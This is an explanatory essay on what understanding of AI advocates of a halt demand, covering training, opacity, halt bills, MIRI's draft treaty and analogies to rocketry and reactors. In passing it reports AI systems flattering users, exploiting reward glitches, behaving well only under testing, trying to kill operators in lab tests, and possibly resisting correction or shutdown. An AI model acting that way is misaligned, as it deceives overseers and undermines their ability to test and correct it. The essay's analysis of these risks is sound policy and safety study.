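# How well must advanced AI be understood before it may be built? The standards set by advocates of a halt

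## What does it mean to say that nobody understands AI, and who wants it halted?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Its most capable systems today are neural networks, very large mathematical functions that engineers fit to data through an automatic process called training. The engineers can describe that process step by step, but they can explain little about why the finished network gives one answer and not another. Because of this gap, some researchers, campaigners and lawmakers want a halt, meaning a legally enforced stop to developing AI beyond some level of capability. Many of them say it should last until people understand the technology well enough to make it safe. They worry most about superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and several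 of them expect that building it with present methods would kill everyone.

What it could mean to understand AI "well enough" depends on what kind of thing a neural network is and what kind of understanding the critics find missing.

### How engineers train a network

A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, takes in text in numerical form and puts out a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. It calculates these probabilities through many layers of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The multipliers are the network's weights, and a large model has billions of them. They start out random, so the first outputs are gibberish.

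Training improves the weights in a loop, and the developer leerob, in *Understanding AI*, lists its steps in order. The network makes a prediction with its current weights. A loss function then turns the error into a single number. If the training text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the usual loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61; at a probability of 0.3 it would be about 1.20. Next, a procedure by the name of backpropagation works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and the others stayed put. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

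w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is one weight, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope that backpropagation found, and η is a small step size that the engineers choose. The loop then repeats an enormous number of times on more text.

This yields a network that continues text but is not yet an assistant. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, host Spencer Greenberg and guest Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described what companies do next. People write example answers for the network to imitate. They also compare pairs of its answers, and a second program learns to predict their preferences and supplies the training signal in their place. For mathematical puzzles, training reinforces the long chains of written reasoning that ended in a correct solution. All of this training adjusts the weights automatically,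 and nobody chooses the value of an individual weight at any stage.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, sum this up in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the slogan that modern AIs are "grown, not crafted". The phrase is the title of the second chapter, and the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, contrasts AIs with traditional handcrafted software. Programmers wrote the process that grows an AI, but not the AI itself. When ordinary software goes wrong, somebody can find the faulty line and change it, but a trained network has no such line. Soares's example is a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. OpenAI could not go into the model and reduce the flattery directly, so it added a written instruction to stop, which by Soares's account largely failed.

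People other than advocates of a halt also compare AI to something grown. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses nearly the same words, borrowed from his co-founder Chris Olah, and compares building these systems to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. In Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares them to a tomato plant, which you can water and weed around without having any idea how it works.

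AI models are opaque even to the companies that build them. A company can read every weight in its own model and record every intermediate number the model computes, but it has trouble interpreting them. As the pseudonymous blogger segyges explains, each word of a poem that a model writes depends on every word of the request, the words of the poem so far, a small random factor and millions or billions of weights. A computer can trace all these dependencies, but the full trace is too long for anyone to take in, and a summary of it usually contains nothing useful.

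Engineers understood older AI better. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers put each number in the program for a reason. They could have said exactly what it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing it would change the play.

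### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Someone who says that nobody understands AI may mean any of four things: that nobody can explain how the system works, predict what it will do, state exactly what it should do, or check that it does it. These problems can occur separately, in everyday life as much as in computing.

To explain a system is to say how its parts produce its behaviour, at a level a person can use. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a car's differential, which lets the two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds in a bend. A person who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and a lecture on quantum fields would be correct but unhelpful. Similarly, researchers know all the arithmetic a neural network performs but mostly cannot say what it accomplishes.

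People can predict what something will do without being able to explain it. A gardener who knows no botany can still predict that a tomato seed will grow into a tomato plant. But that confidence rests on a very long record of tomatoes grown in ordinary soil, and it would be much less justified for an unfamiliar seed in soil that nobody had tried. AI companies likewise predict a good deal about their models by trying them out, but there are no earlier superintelligences on which to base predictions about a new one.

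People have to specify what a system should do, and they can get this wrong even when the machine works perfectly. A babysitter asked to keep the children happy could do so with an evening of sweets and television, which is not what the parents meant. Greenberg recalled game-playing programs that were instructed to score points. Their designers expected them to finish the race, but they went round in circles exploiting a glitch. The problem is subtler with chatbots. Soares points out that when training rewards whatever earns a thumbs-up, the ratings may fit "flatter the user" as well as they fit "help the user", and nothing in the data shows which one the company meant.

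Someone must also check that a system meets its requirements. A front-door lock must open to its own key and to nothing else, but trying every other key in the house doesn't test it against a burglar's pick. Testing an AI has the further problem that the AI may notice the test. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance, current to April 2026, describes the field as quite far from reliable tests of an AI's goals, because an advanced system could behave well under examination for reasons of its own. Existing models have done this in experiments.

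Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend, including in situations unlike its training, which is where most of the difficulty lies. It draws on all four kinds of understanding. Soares bases his argument for pessimism on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do so while both were scarce. Once humans could manufacture any food, the same taste led them to make Oreos. Someone watching early humans could not have told whether they cared about having descendants or merely enjoyed things that tended to produce them, since they would have behaved the same way in either case.

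Greenberg objected that GPT-5 is plainly better behaved than GPT-3 was, which looks like progress. Soares replied that the improvement fits two theories equally well: the network has acquired the intended goals, or it has acquired stand-ins that overlap with them in training. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to show which theory is right. To decide between them, Soares looks at odd failures, such as chatbots that recommend sleep when someone asks in the abstract about a user with signs of psychosis, but encourage the delusion in a real conversation. Such cases show that what a model does may differ from what it can state. They don't settle whether this divergence grows as systems become more capable. On that question, Soares relies mainly on the evolutionary analogy and on theoretical arguments about gradient descent.

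### How much researchers understood by 2026

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI reasoning. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts that researchers working on the problem immediately rejected this claim. Neel Nanda, who runs a team on it at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the Senate, later conceded that it was not true. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all acknowledged, as their critics argue, that the field does not understand its current systems.

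They have more room to disagree about how little is understood. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability, the research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it would need to be. The figure is best read as a statement of their outlook, since it is a guess that spans a factor of a hundred and they are campaigning for a halt. They are not hostile to the field, though, and once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it.

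By 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, researchers had explained how language models represent some concepts and carry out certain simple tasks, and one laboratory, Transluce, had traced an arithmetic error to its source inside a model and removed it. A short explainer from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it still describes what happens between a model's input and its output as a mystery. But nobody has anything like the number-by-number account for a leading model that Deep Blue's builders could give for their machine.

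### Who wants a halt, and of what kind

Proposals for a halt differ in how it would end. A timed pause ends after a set period. In the best-known request for one, a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause like this gives people more time, but its end does not depend on what anyone learns while it lasts. MIRI sees a short pause mostly as a stopgap during which governments could set up something longer, perhaps after an AI disaster has frightened them.

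A prohibition with a lifting condition has no fixed end date and lasts until the condition set in the proposal is met. MIRI, a Californian non-profit that has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, supports this kind of prohibition. It wants governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development worldwide, and then probably to use it for a long moratorium while the science catches up. Work on narrow systems for medicine and biology could continue in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute moved to a conditional demand in 2025, with a public statement against building superintelligence before there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

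PauseAI, a grassroots campaign, demands a conditional pause, although its name suggests a timed one. PauseAI (2024) proposed to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, its organisers ask for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually backed by an international treaty, and describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, not the goal itself.

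A permanent ban here means a law that has no provision for its own end, though a later legislature could repeal it like any ordinary statute. ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies lawmakers, campaigns to stop anyone anywhere from creating superintelligence. Its *Superintelligent AI* lists more than 125 UK lawmakers as supporters of the campaign. The group drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026. The bill's opening clause says the aim is to "achieve and maintain" the prevention of such systems within the country, and it does not mention when prevention might end.

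Sobel argued in Parliament that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel has also proposed a "kill switch" power over dangerous AI, but argued in PoliticsHome that it has limits against systems more capable than the engineers in charge of them. The bill will probably fail. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government will not back this one, though it is considering narrower measures on national security.

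In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process. Besides citing the dangers, Sanders said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the heads of the major companies themselves admit they do not fully understand the technology. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop work on AI data centres until national safeguards exist. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* lists workers' incomes and electricity prices among the things to safeguard.

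The superintelligence bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both chambers, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than is usual. Its definition covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. ControlAI reserves the word for AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, so a system could fall under the American ban well before it met ControlAI's definition.

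## Under what written conditions would a halt end?

Advocates of a halt have set out their demands in open letters, a draft treaty and several bills. Most of these texts set a condition for AI development to continue. The condition may be new knowledge (such as a working method of alignment), a new institution or public consent. The bans on superintelligence that lawmakers proposed in London and Washington in September 2026 contain no such condition.

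### From six months to a scientific consensus

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Senator Sanders's staff reprinted these lines in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to one of his bills.

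The letter's signatories also called on developers and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They took that phrase from criminal law without explaining what would count as evidence, and they did not make the end of the pause depend on meeting this standard. No leading laboratory paused, so nobody had to decide whether six months had been enough.

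The institute's next attempt, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, sets no end date. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording, which is one sentence long. The signatories call for a prohibition on superintelligence that stays in place until the technology has "strong public buy-in" and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable. They define superintelligence as an AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

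The condition on knowledge would be met once enough scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe, and it names no specific fact about AI that they would have to establish first. Public buy-in is a separate condition, so a superintelligence that every expert thought safe would still be illegal if the public didn't want it. The sentence doesn't specify who would measure scientific agreement or public support.

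The signatories interpret the statement differently. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio sets a much higher bar, saying that scientists must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the US National Security Council, wants developers and their funders, rather than the scientists the statement refers to, to know that the technology cannot escape human control.

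Others seem to oppose superintelligence under any conditions. The actor Stephen Fry argues that it would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, any consensus that it is safe would be wrong. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls building smarter-than-human machines immoral and completely unnecessary, and more research would presumably not change that. The statement's loose wording allowed all of them to sign and probably helped the institute gather names, but it makes the signatures poor evidence of agreement on when the prohibition should end.

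### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has published the most detailed conditions for lifting a halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher asked for "justified confidence" that development could continue without catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a full treaty and suggested what might justify lifting it.

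Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI, measured as a total number of arithmetic operations. A training run of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers commonly exceeded this limit even in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose computing because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, which is also a reason they want the treaty.

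The draft would also forbid research into better training methods. According to an estimate the authors cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had earlier taken 9 × 10²⁴, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. After ten years, the factor would be about 59,000. A halt with a fixed end date might tolerate some of this improvement, but one that lasts until a condition is met could not rely on a fixed ceiling on operations while methods kept improving.

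The authors want the agreement to persist until the conditions around AI development "are no longer catastrophically dangerous", and they suggest four things this might require:

- a strong field of alignment research with "a years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems"
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
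- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

They write that the conditions "may include" these and that the details "remain open to debate".

Of the four, the track record looks the most useful, because outsiders could inspect it. A field can wrongly agree that its methods work, but it is harder to solve one problem after another for years by luck. During the halt, however, researchers could build that record only on models below the ceiling, unless the treaty's technical body made an exception for a larger run, which the draft allows for safety evaluations and some other purposes. In the same paper, Scher and colleagues argue that far tougher alignment problems are likely to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, years of success on permitted models would leave out the cases that matter most. Someone would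 still have to argue from those results that the methods would work on a system nobody had tried, and the authors do not explain what would make such an argument good enough.

In its summary of the draft, MIRI expects that the halt could last decades because the field is immature and large neural networks are opaque. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten than for a short one that leaders have to extend.

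One objection is that AI could do the alignment research itself, so a short pause would suffice. OpenAI set up a team to pursue this and later disbanded it, and Anthropic has worked on the same idea. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems of roughly human ability may be unable to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would pose more of the danger the research is meant to remove. The plan also requires either that the systems doing the research are already aligned, or that people can get useful work out of them when they are not. Models have become much better at research since 2025, which weakens the concern about their ability but does little to address the concern about whether they can be trusted.

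### How the treaty would end

The suggested conditions are in the authors' explanation of the treaty, not in its articles. Article XV makes the agreement of unlimited duration. Article XIV lets an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, amend the agreement by consensus. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Every three years all parties would meet to review whether the agreement was serving its purposes. Neither article sets out a procedure for ending the halt or obliges the Council to check the suggested conditions before it acts. As drafted, the United States and China could therefore end the halt whenever they both wanted to, and either could prevent the other from ending it.

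They could also relax it gradually. The technical body may raise the ceiling on training without amending the treaty, unless either power vetoes the change. The ceiling might therefore rise a long way before anyone had to judge whether alignment research justified the increase. Developing superintelligence would presumably still require an amendment, because Article I forbids developing it "by any means".

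A country could not avoid the conditions by leaving. To leave, it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then began building superintelligence, other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

Treaties without an end date, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, are common. The authors point out that such agreements can still end when states replace them or withdraw, as the United States did in 2019 from its 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. They accept that their own treaty might fail too. If a secret project seemed likely to succeed, leaders might have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If they chose to build it, the halt would end with none of the conditions met.

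An appendix sketches six stages the whole process might follow. In the fifth, countries work on the problems blocking safe superintelligence, and in the sixth they put the solutions into practice. The authors describe no test or vote between these stages, but they offer the sequence only as a hypothetical scenario and expect the list of problems to change as people learn more.

### Conditions that better understanding would not meet

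Two of MIRI's four suggestions would still apply if researchers understood AI perfectly. They are controls on misuse and on proliferation, meaning the spread of dangerous AI and the means to build it. MIRI wants these controls because an aligned system does what its builders intend, and some builders may intend to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

Success at alignment could make the political danger worse. Scher and colleagues argue that whoever first controls an aligned superintelligence may gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power. On the present course, they expect a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, to build it under minimal public oversight, leaving one to ten people in control. A globally monitored project would be one answer, though the paper gives few details of who would run it or how they would share the results.

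The authors add that world leaders "may also wish" to require progress on unemployment, concentration of power, geopolitical destabilisation and misuse before lifting the restrictions. Part of their argument is that even if someone solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to understand and deal with these other problems, and nobody knows how hard they are.

There is a case against adding such conditions. Scher and colleagues justify a halt mainly by the risk of extinction, and they think humanity could probably survive the other dangers, including unprecedented catastrophes. It isn't obvious that a measure as drastic as a worldwide research ban should stay in force because of unemployment, which governments have other ways to address. Unemployment also has no clear end point. Scher and colleagues ask leaders only to "solve or mitigate" it, and a determined opponent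 of AI could always find the mitigation inadequate. On the other hand, they expect some support for a halt from governments that care little about misalignment but worry about jobs or stability, and those governments would want their own concerns among the conditions.

PauseAI's 2024 proposal also combines a technical condition with a political one, asking for both safe methods and democratic control. Its British affiliate, PauseAI UK (2026), told Parliament in January that its case for a pause rests on the documented risks of autonomous and adaptive systems. Such evidence can justify starting a pause, but it gives little help in deciding when to end it.

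ControlAI's strategy paper *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes three phases. Governments would first prevent superintelligence for twenty years, then build a stable system of international oversight. In the last phase, researchers would develop a science of intelligence, including reliable ways to measure it, as a foundation for transformative AI under human control. The plan therefore sets both a minimum term and a requirement for knowledge. That requirement goes beyond expert consensus, because the science would have to support the engineering of systems that are safe by design. ControlAI included none of this in the law it later drafted for Britain.

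### Bans with no lifting condition

That law is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had a draft by May 2026, which the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published the bill on 7 September (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026), and Alex Sobel presented it to Parliament the next day. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and the government again declined (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

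ControlAI's May draft defines the banned system as an AI that could seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law quotes a nearly identical definition from the version that Sobel introduced. The definition does not depend on the system's goals or on how well its builders understand it.

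Good safety practice would be little help in court. A person who set out to build a superintelligence could not defend themselves by citing the benefits they hoped for or the voluntary codes and commitments they had followed. If someone were accused of recklessness, the court would have to consider whether they took precautions beyond those the law required, but it would count only precautions against creating a superintelligence, not those meant "to manage risks arising from" one. Solving alignment completely would therefore be no defence, and the developer could still go to prison for life.

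Understanding could perhaps matter in one way. If engineers could build a very capable system that was unable to act against the state, something like what Bengio has in mind, it might fall outside the definition. They would have to show that the system lacked the ability to act against the state, not just the inclination. They would also have to build it without breaking the bill's other rules, which make it a crime to have AI systems carry out AI research with little human direction. The rules also require developers to avoid material improvements in certain skills, including hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.

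The draft does require evidence for measures short of its ban on superintelligence. Before ordering developers to take precautions against such improvements, the Home Secretary must show Parliament which threats the precautions address, how each precaution would work, and why together they give "a reasonable degree of assurance". The minister must review that assessment at least every six months, taking account of the best scientific evidence and new methods for testing AI. Emergency orders to individual developers last at most six months unless the minister renews them and gives reasons. The ban on superintelligence has no similar review. The minister must report each year on international risks and progress towards a treaty, but need not consider whether anyone has learnt to build such a system safely.

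Sobel's public argument is narrower than the bill. Sobel warned in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods". Taken literally, this leaves room for better methods. Parliament could repeal the law if someone found them, so the bill does not strictly need a condition for lifting the halt. Without one, however, a later Parliament would have no guidance in the bill on what should count as better.

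### A pause that ends with a regulator

The Sanders–Casar bill includes a condition for ending its pause on advanced AI but none for ending its ban on superintelligence. When the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026, they had not yet released the full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), so the conditions they gave come from a one-page summary.

The pause would end once a new federal regulator had its rules and review process in place. Sanders and Casar add in their summary that the rules should ensure safe and secure development, and that a board of AI experts would advise the agency. But the pause would end whatever the rules required, so the sponsors have in effect left the future agency to decide how much understanding is enough. A cautious regulator might write rules that no company could satisfy, and a lenient one might let training resume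 with AI no better understood than before.

The permanent ban has no such provision for ending. The bill's broad definition is based on performance, so a system that merely matched people would be illegal even if its makers could control it perfectly. Sanders, however, described the ban's target as systems "that humanity cannot fully control", which sounds like a condition that better science could meet. The announcement and the summary also differ on systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting commands to shut down. The ban extends to these systems in the announcement, but in the summary the regulator supervises the removal of such abilities, which suggests that a developer could repair the system and carry on.

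Bernie Sanders's Senate office also presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. In 2025 Meta said that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced beyond what they could operate safely and safeguards were not in place. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. These promises implied that work could resume once the safeguards were in place. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, the pause on advanced AI partly keeps that idea, but a regulator, not the company, would judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

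The data centre moratorium, an earlier Sanders bill, comes closest to putting the scientists' demand into law. The U.S. Senate (2026) text went to the Commerce Committee on 25 March. Before its operative clauses, a draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the 2025 statement, which calls for scientific consensus and public buy-in. The clause that would end the moratorium mentions neither. As quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, it requires comprehensive legislation that ensures "the safety and prosperity of the American people" and "expressly terminates the moratorium". Congress would judge whether its own legislation met these conditions, and it could repeal the moratorium at any time anyway. The clause probably does little more than stop companies from arguing that a lesser AI law had implicitly ended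 the moratorium.

### The conditions side by side

The table lists what each text would require before development could go on. A dash means the text, or its sponsors' summary, states no condition of that kind.

| Proposal | Knowledge | Institutions | Public consent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", as an aim of the pause | Outside experts to oversee the protocols | – | At least six months |
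| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | A science of intelligence | Stable international oversight | – | Twenty years |
| PauseAI's proposal, 2024 | People know how to build the systems safely | Democratic control | – | – |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably | – | Strong public buy-in | – |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Years of solved alignment problems; consensus that the methods work | Controls on misuse and proliferation; a globally monitored project; optional action on unemployment and concentration of power | – | Possibly decades |
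| Data centre moratorium, March 2026 | – | A later law that expressly ends it | – | – |
| UK bill, draft of May 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Sanders and Casar, ban on superintelligence, September 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Sanders and Casar, pause on other advanced AI, September 2026 | – | A working regulator with rules and model reviews | – | – |

None of the bills has an entry under knowledge, although their sponsors argue for them by saying that nobody understands or controls the technology. The campaigners' texts do have entries, but most of these name either the desired result, safety, or the state of expert opinion. They give little indication of what anyone would have to be able to explain, predict or check. The years of solved problems in MIRI's draft come nearest to a definition, but the draft leaves open which problems, on which systems, and for how many years.

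## What would an engineering science of AI have to predict?

MIRI's draft treaty calls for years of work solving alignment problems but doesn't specify what researchers should be able to do by the end. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a fuller answer in their book and its online supplement, mostly by comparing AI with other kinds of engineering. They want a predictive theory, a body of knowledge that lets people work out how a system will behave in untested conditions. Rocket engineers have such a theory, but it isn't obvious that AI needs one, because the first aeroplane builders mostly lacked one and still managed to fly.

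### Alchemy and chemistry

The book's eleventh chapter is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", and the online *Resources for Chapter 11* cover the AI companies' plans for aligning a superintelligence. Another supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, explains the comparison. Alchemists in the year 1100 had many plans for turning lead into gold. None could have worked, because the alchemists knew nothing of atomic physics, which today's experts use to turn tiny amounts of lead into gold. Yudkowsky and Soares think an outsider who hears that AI companies have half a dozen safety plans would be wrong to assume that one of them will probably succeed, when none of the planners knows how the AI works.

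Alchemists did, however, learn to distil alcohol and make strong acids without a correct theory of matter. An immature field can succeed at some tasks, so advocates of a halt who compare AI to alchemy need a separate argument that aligning a superintelligence is more like making gold than like making acid.

AI researchers used the word "alchemy" before the campaigners did. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, told a large machine learning conference in 2017 that the field had become alchemy. Yann LeCun, then the head of Facebook's AI research, answered that working machines had usually come before the theory of them, citing the steam engine and the aeroplane.

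Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that measurements are of little use without a theory to interpret them. Their example is OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When critics warned that the hull would fail, OceanGate pointed to the sensors it had fitted to monitor the strain. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change, but nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives and then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. The lack of a theory was only part of the problem, since OceanGate had fired its director of marine operations after he warned in 2018 that repeated pressure could damage the hull.

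AI developers also get ambiguous results. Researchers can sometimes get a model to try to kill its operators in a laboratory test, but they cannot tell how much it is acting out a familiar story about AI and how much it is planning.

Yudkowsky and Soares have not written a specification for the theory they want, but the questions they think nobody can answer come close to one. Before building a system, its makers would need to predict:

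- what it will be able to do, and especially whether it could overpower people or resist correction
- what goals the planned training will give it, including when several different goals would earn the same score
- how those goals will shift as it becomes more capable, discovers new options, changes itself and builds successors
- which internal measurements would reveal a dangerous shift, and what to do about one

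The authors say more about goals than about abilities. But unless developers can predict the next system's abilities, they cannot know whether it will still be safe to test.

Developers often fail at much easier predictions about training. Soares told Clearer Thinking that when Elon Musk found the chatbot Grok too "woke", its makers retrained it a little, and it began calling itself Hitler. They could see the result and try again, but they had not known beforehand what the change would do.

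### How exact the theory would have to be

A theory could be good enough without predicting every word an AI writes. Yudkowsky addresses this in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world where people have aircraft and early rockets but have never discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks a pilot can point the craft at the Moon and correct the course on the way. Beth, who works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", replies that nobody can yet describe any path that ends at the Moon.

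Beth's institute is studying a cannonball. On a perfectly round Earth with no air, how fast must a gun fire it so that it circles the planet for ever? Anyone with Newton's laws can answer in a line. The ball stays in orbit when gravity supplies exactly the acceleration needed for a circle:

v²/R = g, so v = √(gR) ≈ √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

Here v is the ball's speed, R the Earth's radius in metres and g the acceleration due to gravity at the surface. Beth argues that people who could land on the Moon would find this problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it, even though no one intends to travel by cannon. MIRI had a similar puzzle at the time, about how an AI that designs a successor could be confident that the successor would keep the original AI's goals. Failing at such simplified problems is good evidence that a field is not ready, though solving them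 is much weaker evidence that it is.

Beth accepts that winds are unpredictable and that the rocket will need steering. She wants to get from roughly no chance of success to some chance, and doesn't ask for certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* that a designer could in principle give an AI some tolerance for error, "if you know what you're doing".

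*A Closer Look at Before and After* sets a much higher bar in a footnote. In its example, aliens offer humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, but humanity will be destroyed if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which has passed a thousand tests, and they ask permission to launch. A regulator would have to refuse, because the theory fails at such speeds, and almost the only hints of this are small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

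The failure would be well hidden. Newton's theory leaves 43 arcseconds a century of Mercury's drift unexplained, or about a hundredth of a degree. Its formula for kinetic energy is wrong by about one part in a billion at the speed of a Moon rocket, but at nine-tenths of the speed of light the true energy is more than three times what the formula gives.

Beth's world lacks Newton's laws in the 2018 story, and in the 2025 story those laws are not enough. The two stories are consistent, because in the second the destination is much further from anything the scientists have tested. Anyone who wants to build superintelligence therefore needs a theory that holds as far as the system will go, but nobody can be sure from a theory's past successes how far it will hold. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this conclusion themselves. They doubt that a realistic regulator could tell that permission to build should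 still be refused, which is one reason they would rather humanity backed away from the problem altogether.

The book also compares AI with nuclear reactors and computer security. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the lessons the book draws from each. A reactor can run away faster than people can respond, and its margin for error may be narrow. A computer's defences must hold in the odd cases that an intelligent attacker looks for.

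Reactor physicists know the margin between a controllable chain reaction and a runaway one. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces the next, which is k times as large. If k is 1.001 and a generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold in one second. But a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65% for uranium-235, emerges after a delay, which stretches the average generation to roughly a tenth of a second. The same k then gives growth of about 1% a second, which operators can control. If k rises past about 1.0065, the delayed neutrons no longer slow the growth.

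Enrico Fermi's team knew about delayed neutrons before they started the first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942. They counted neutrons as they stacked layers of graphite and uranium, and used the trend to predict, to within about a layer, when the pile would sustain a reaction. They therefore knew where the dangerous threshold was before they crossed it. AI developers have no equivalent of k, which measures how close a reactor is to that threshold.

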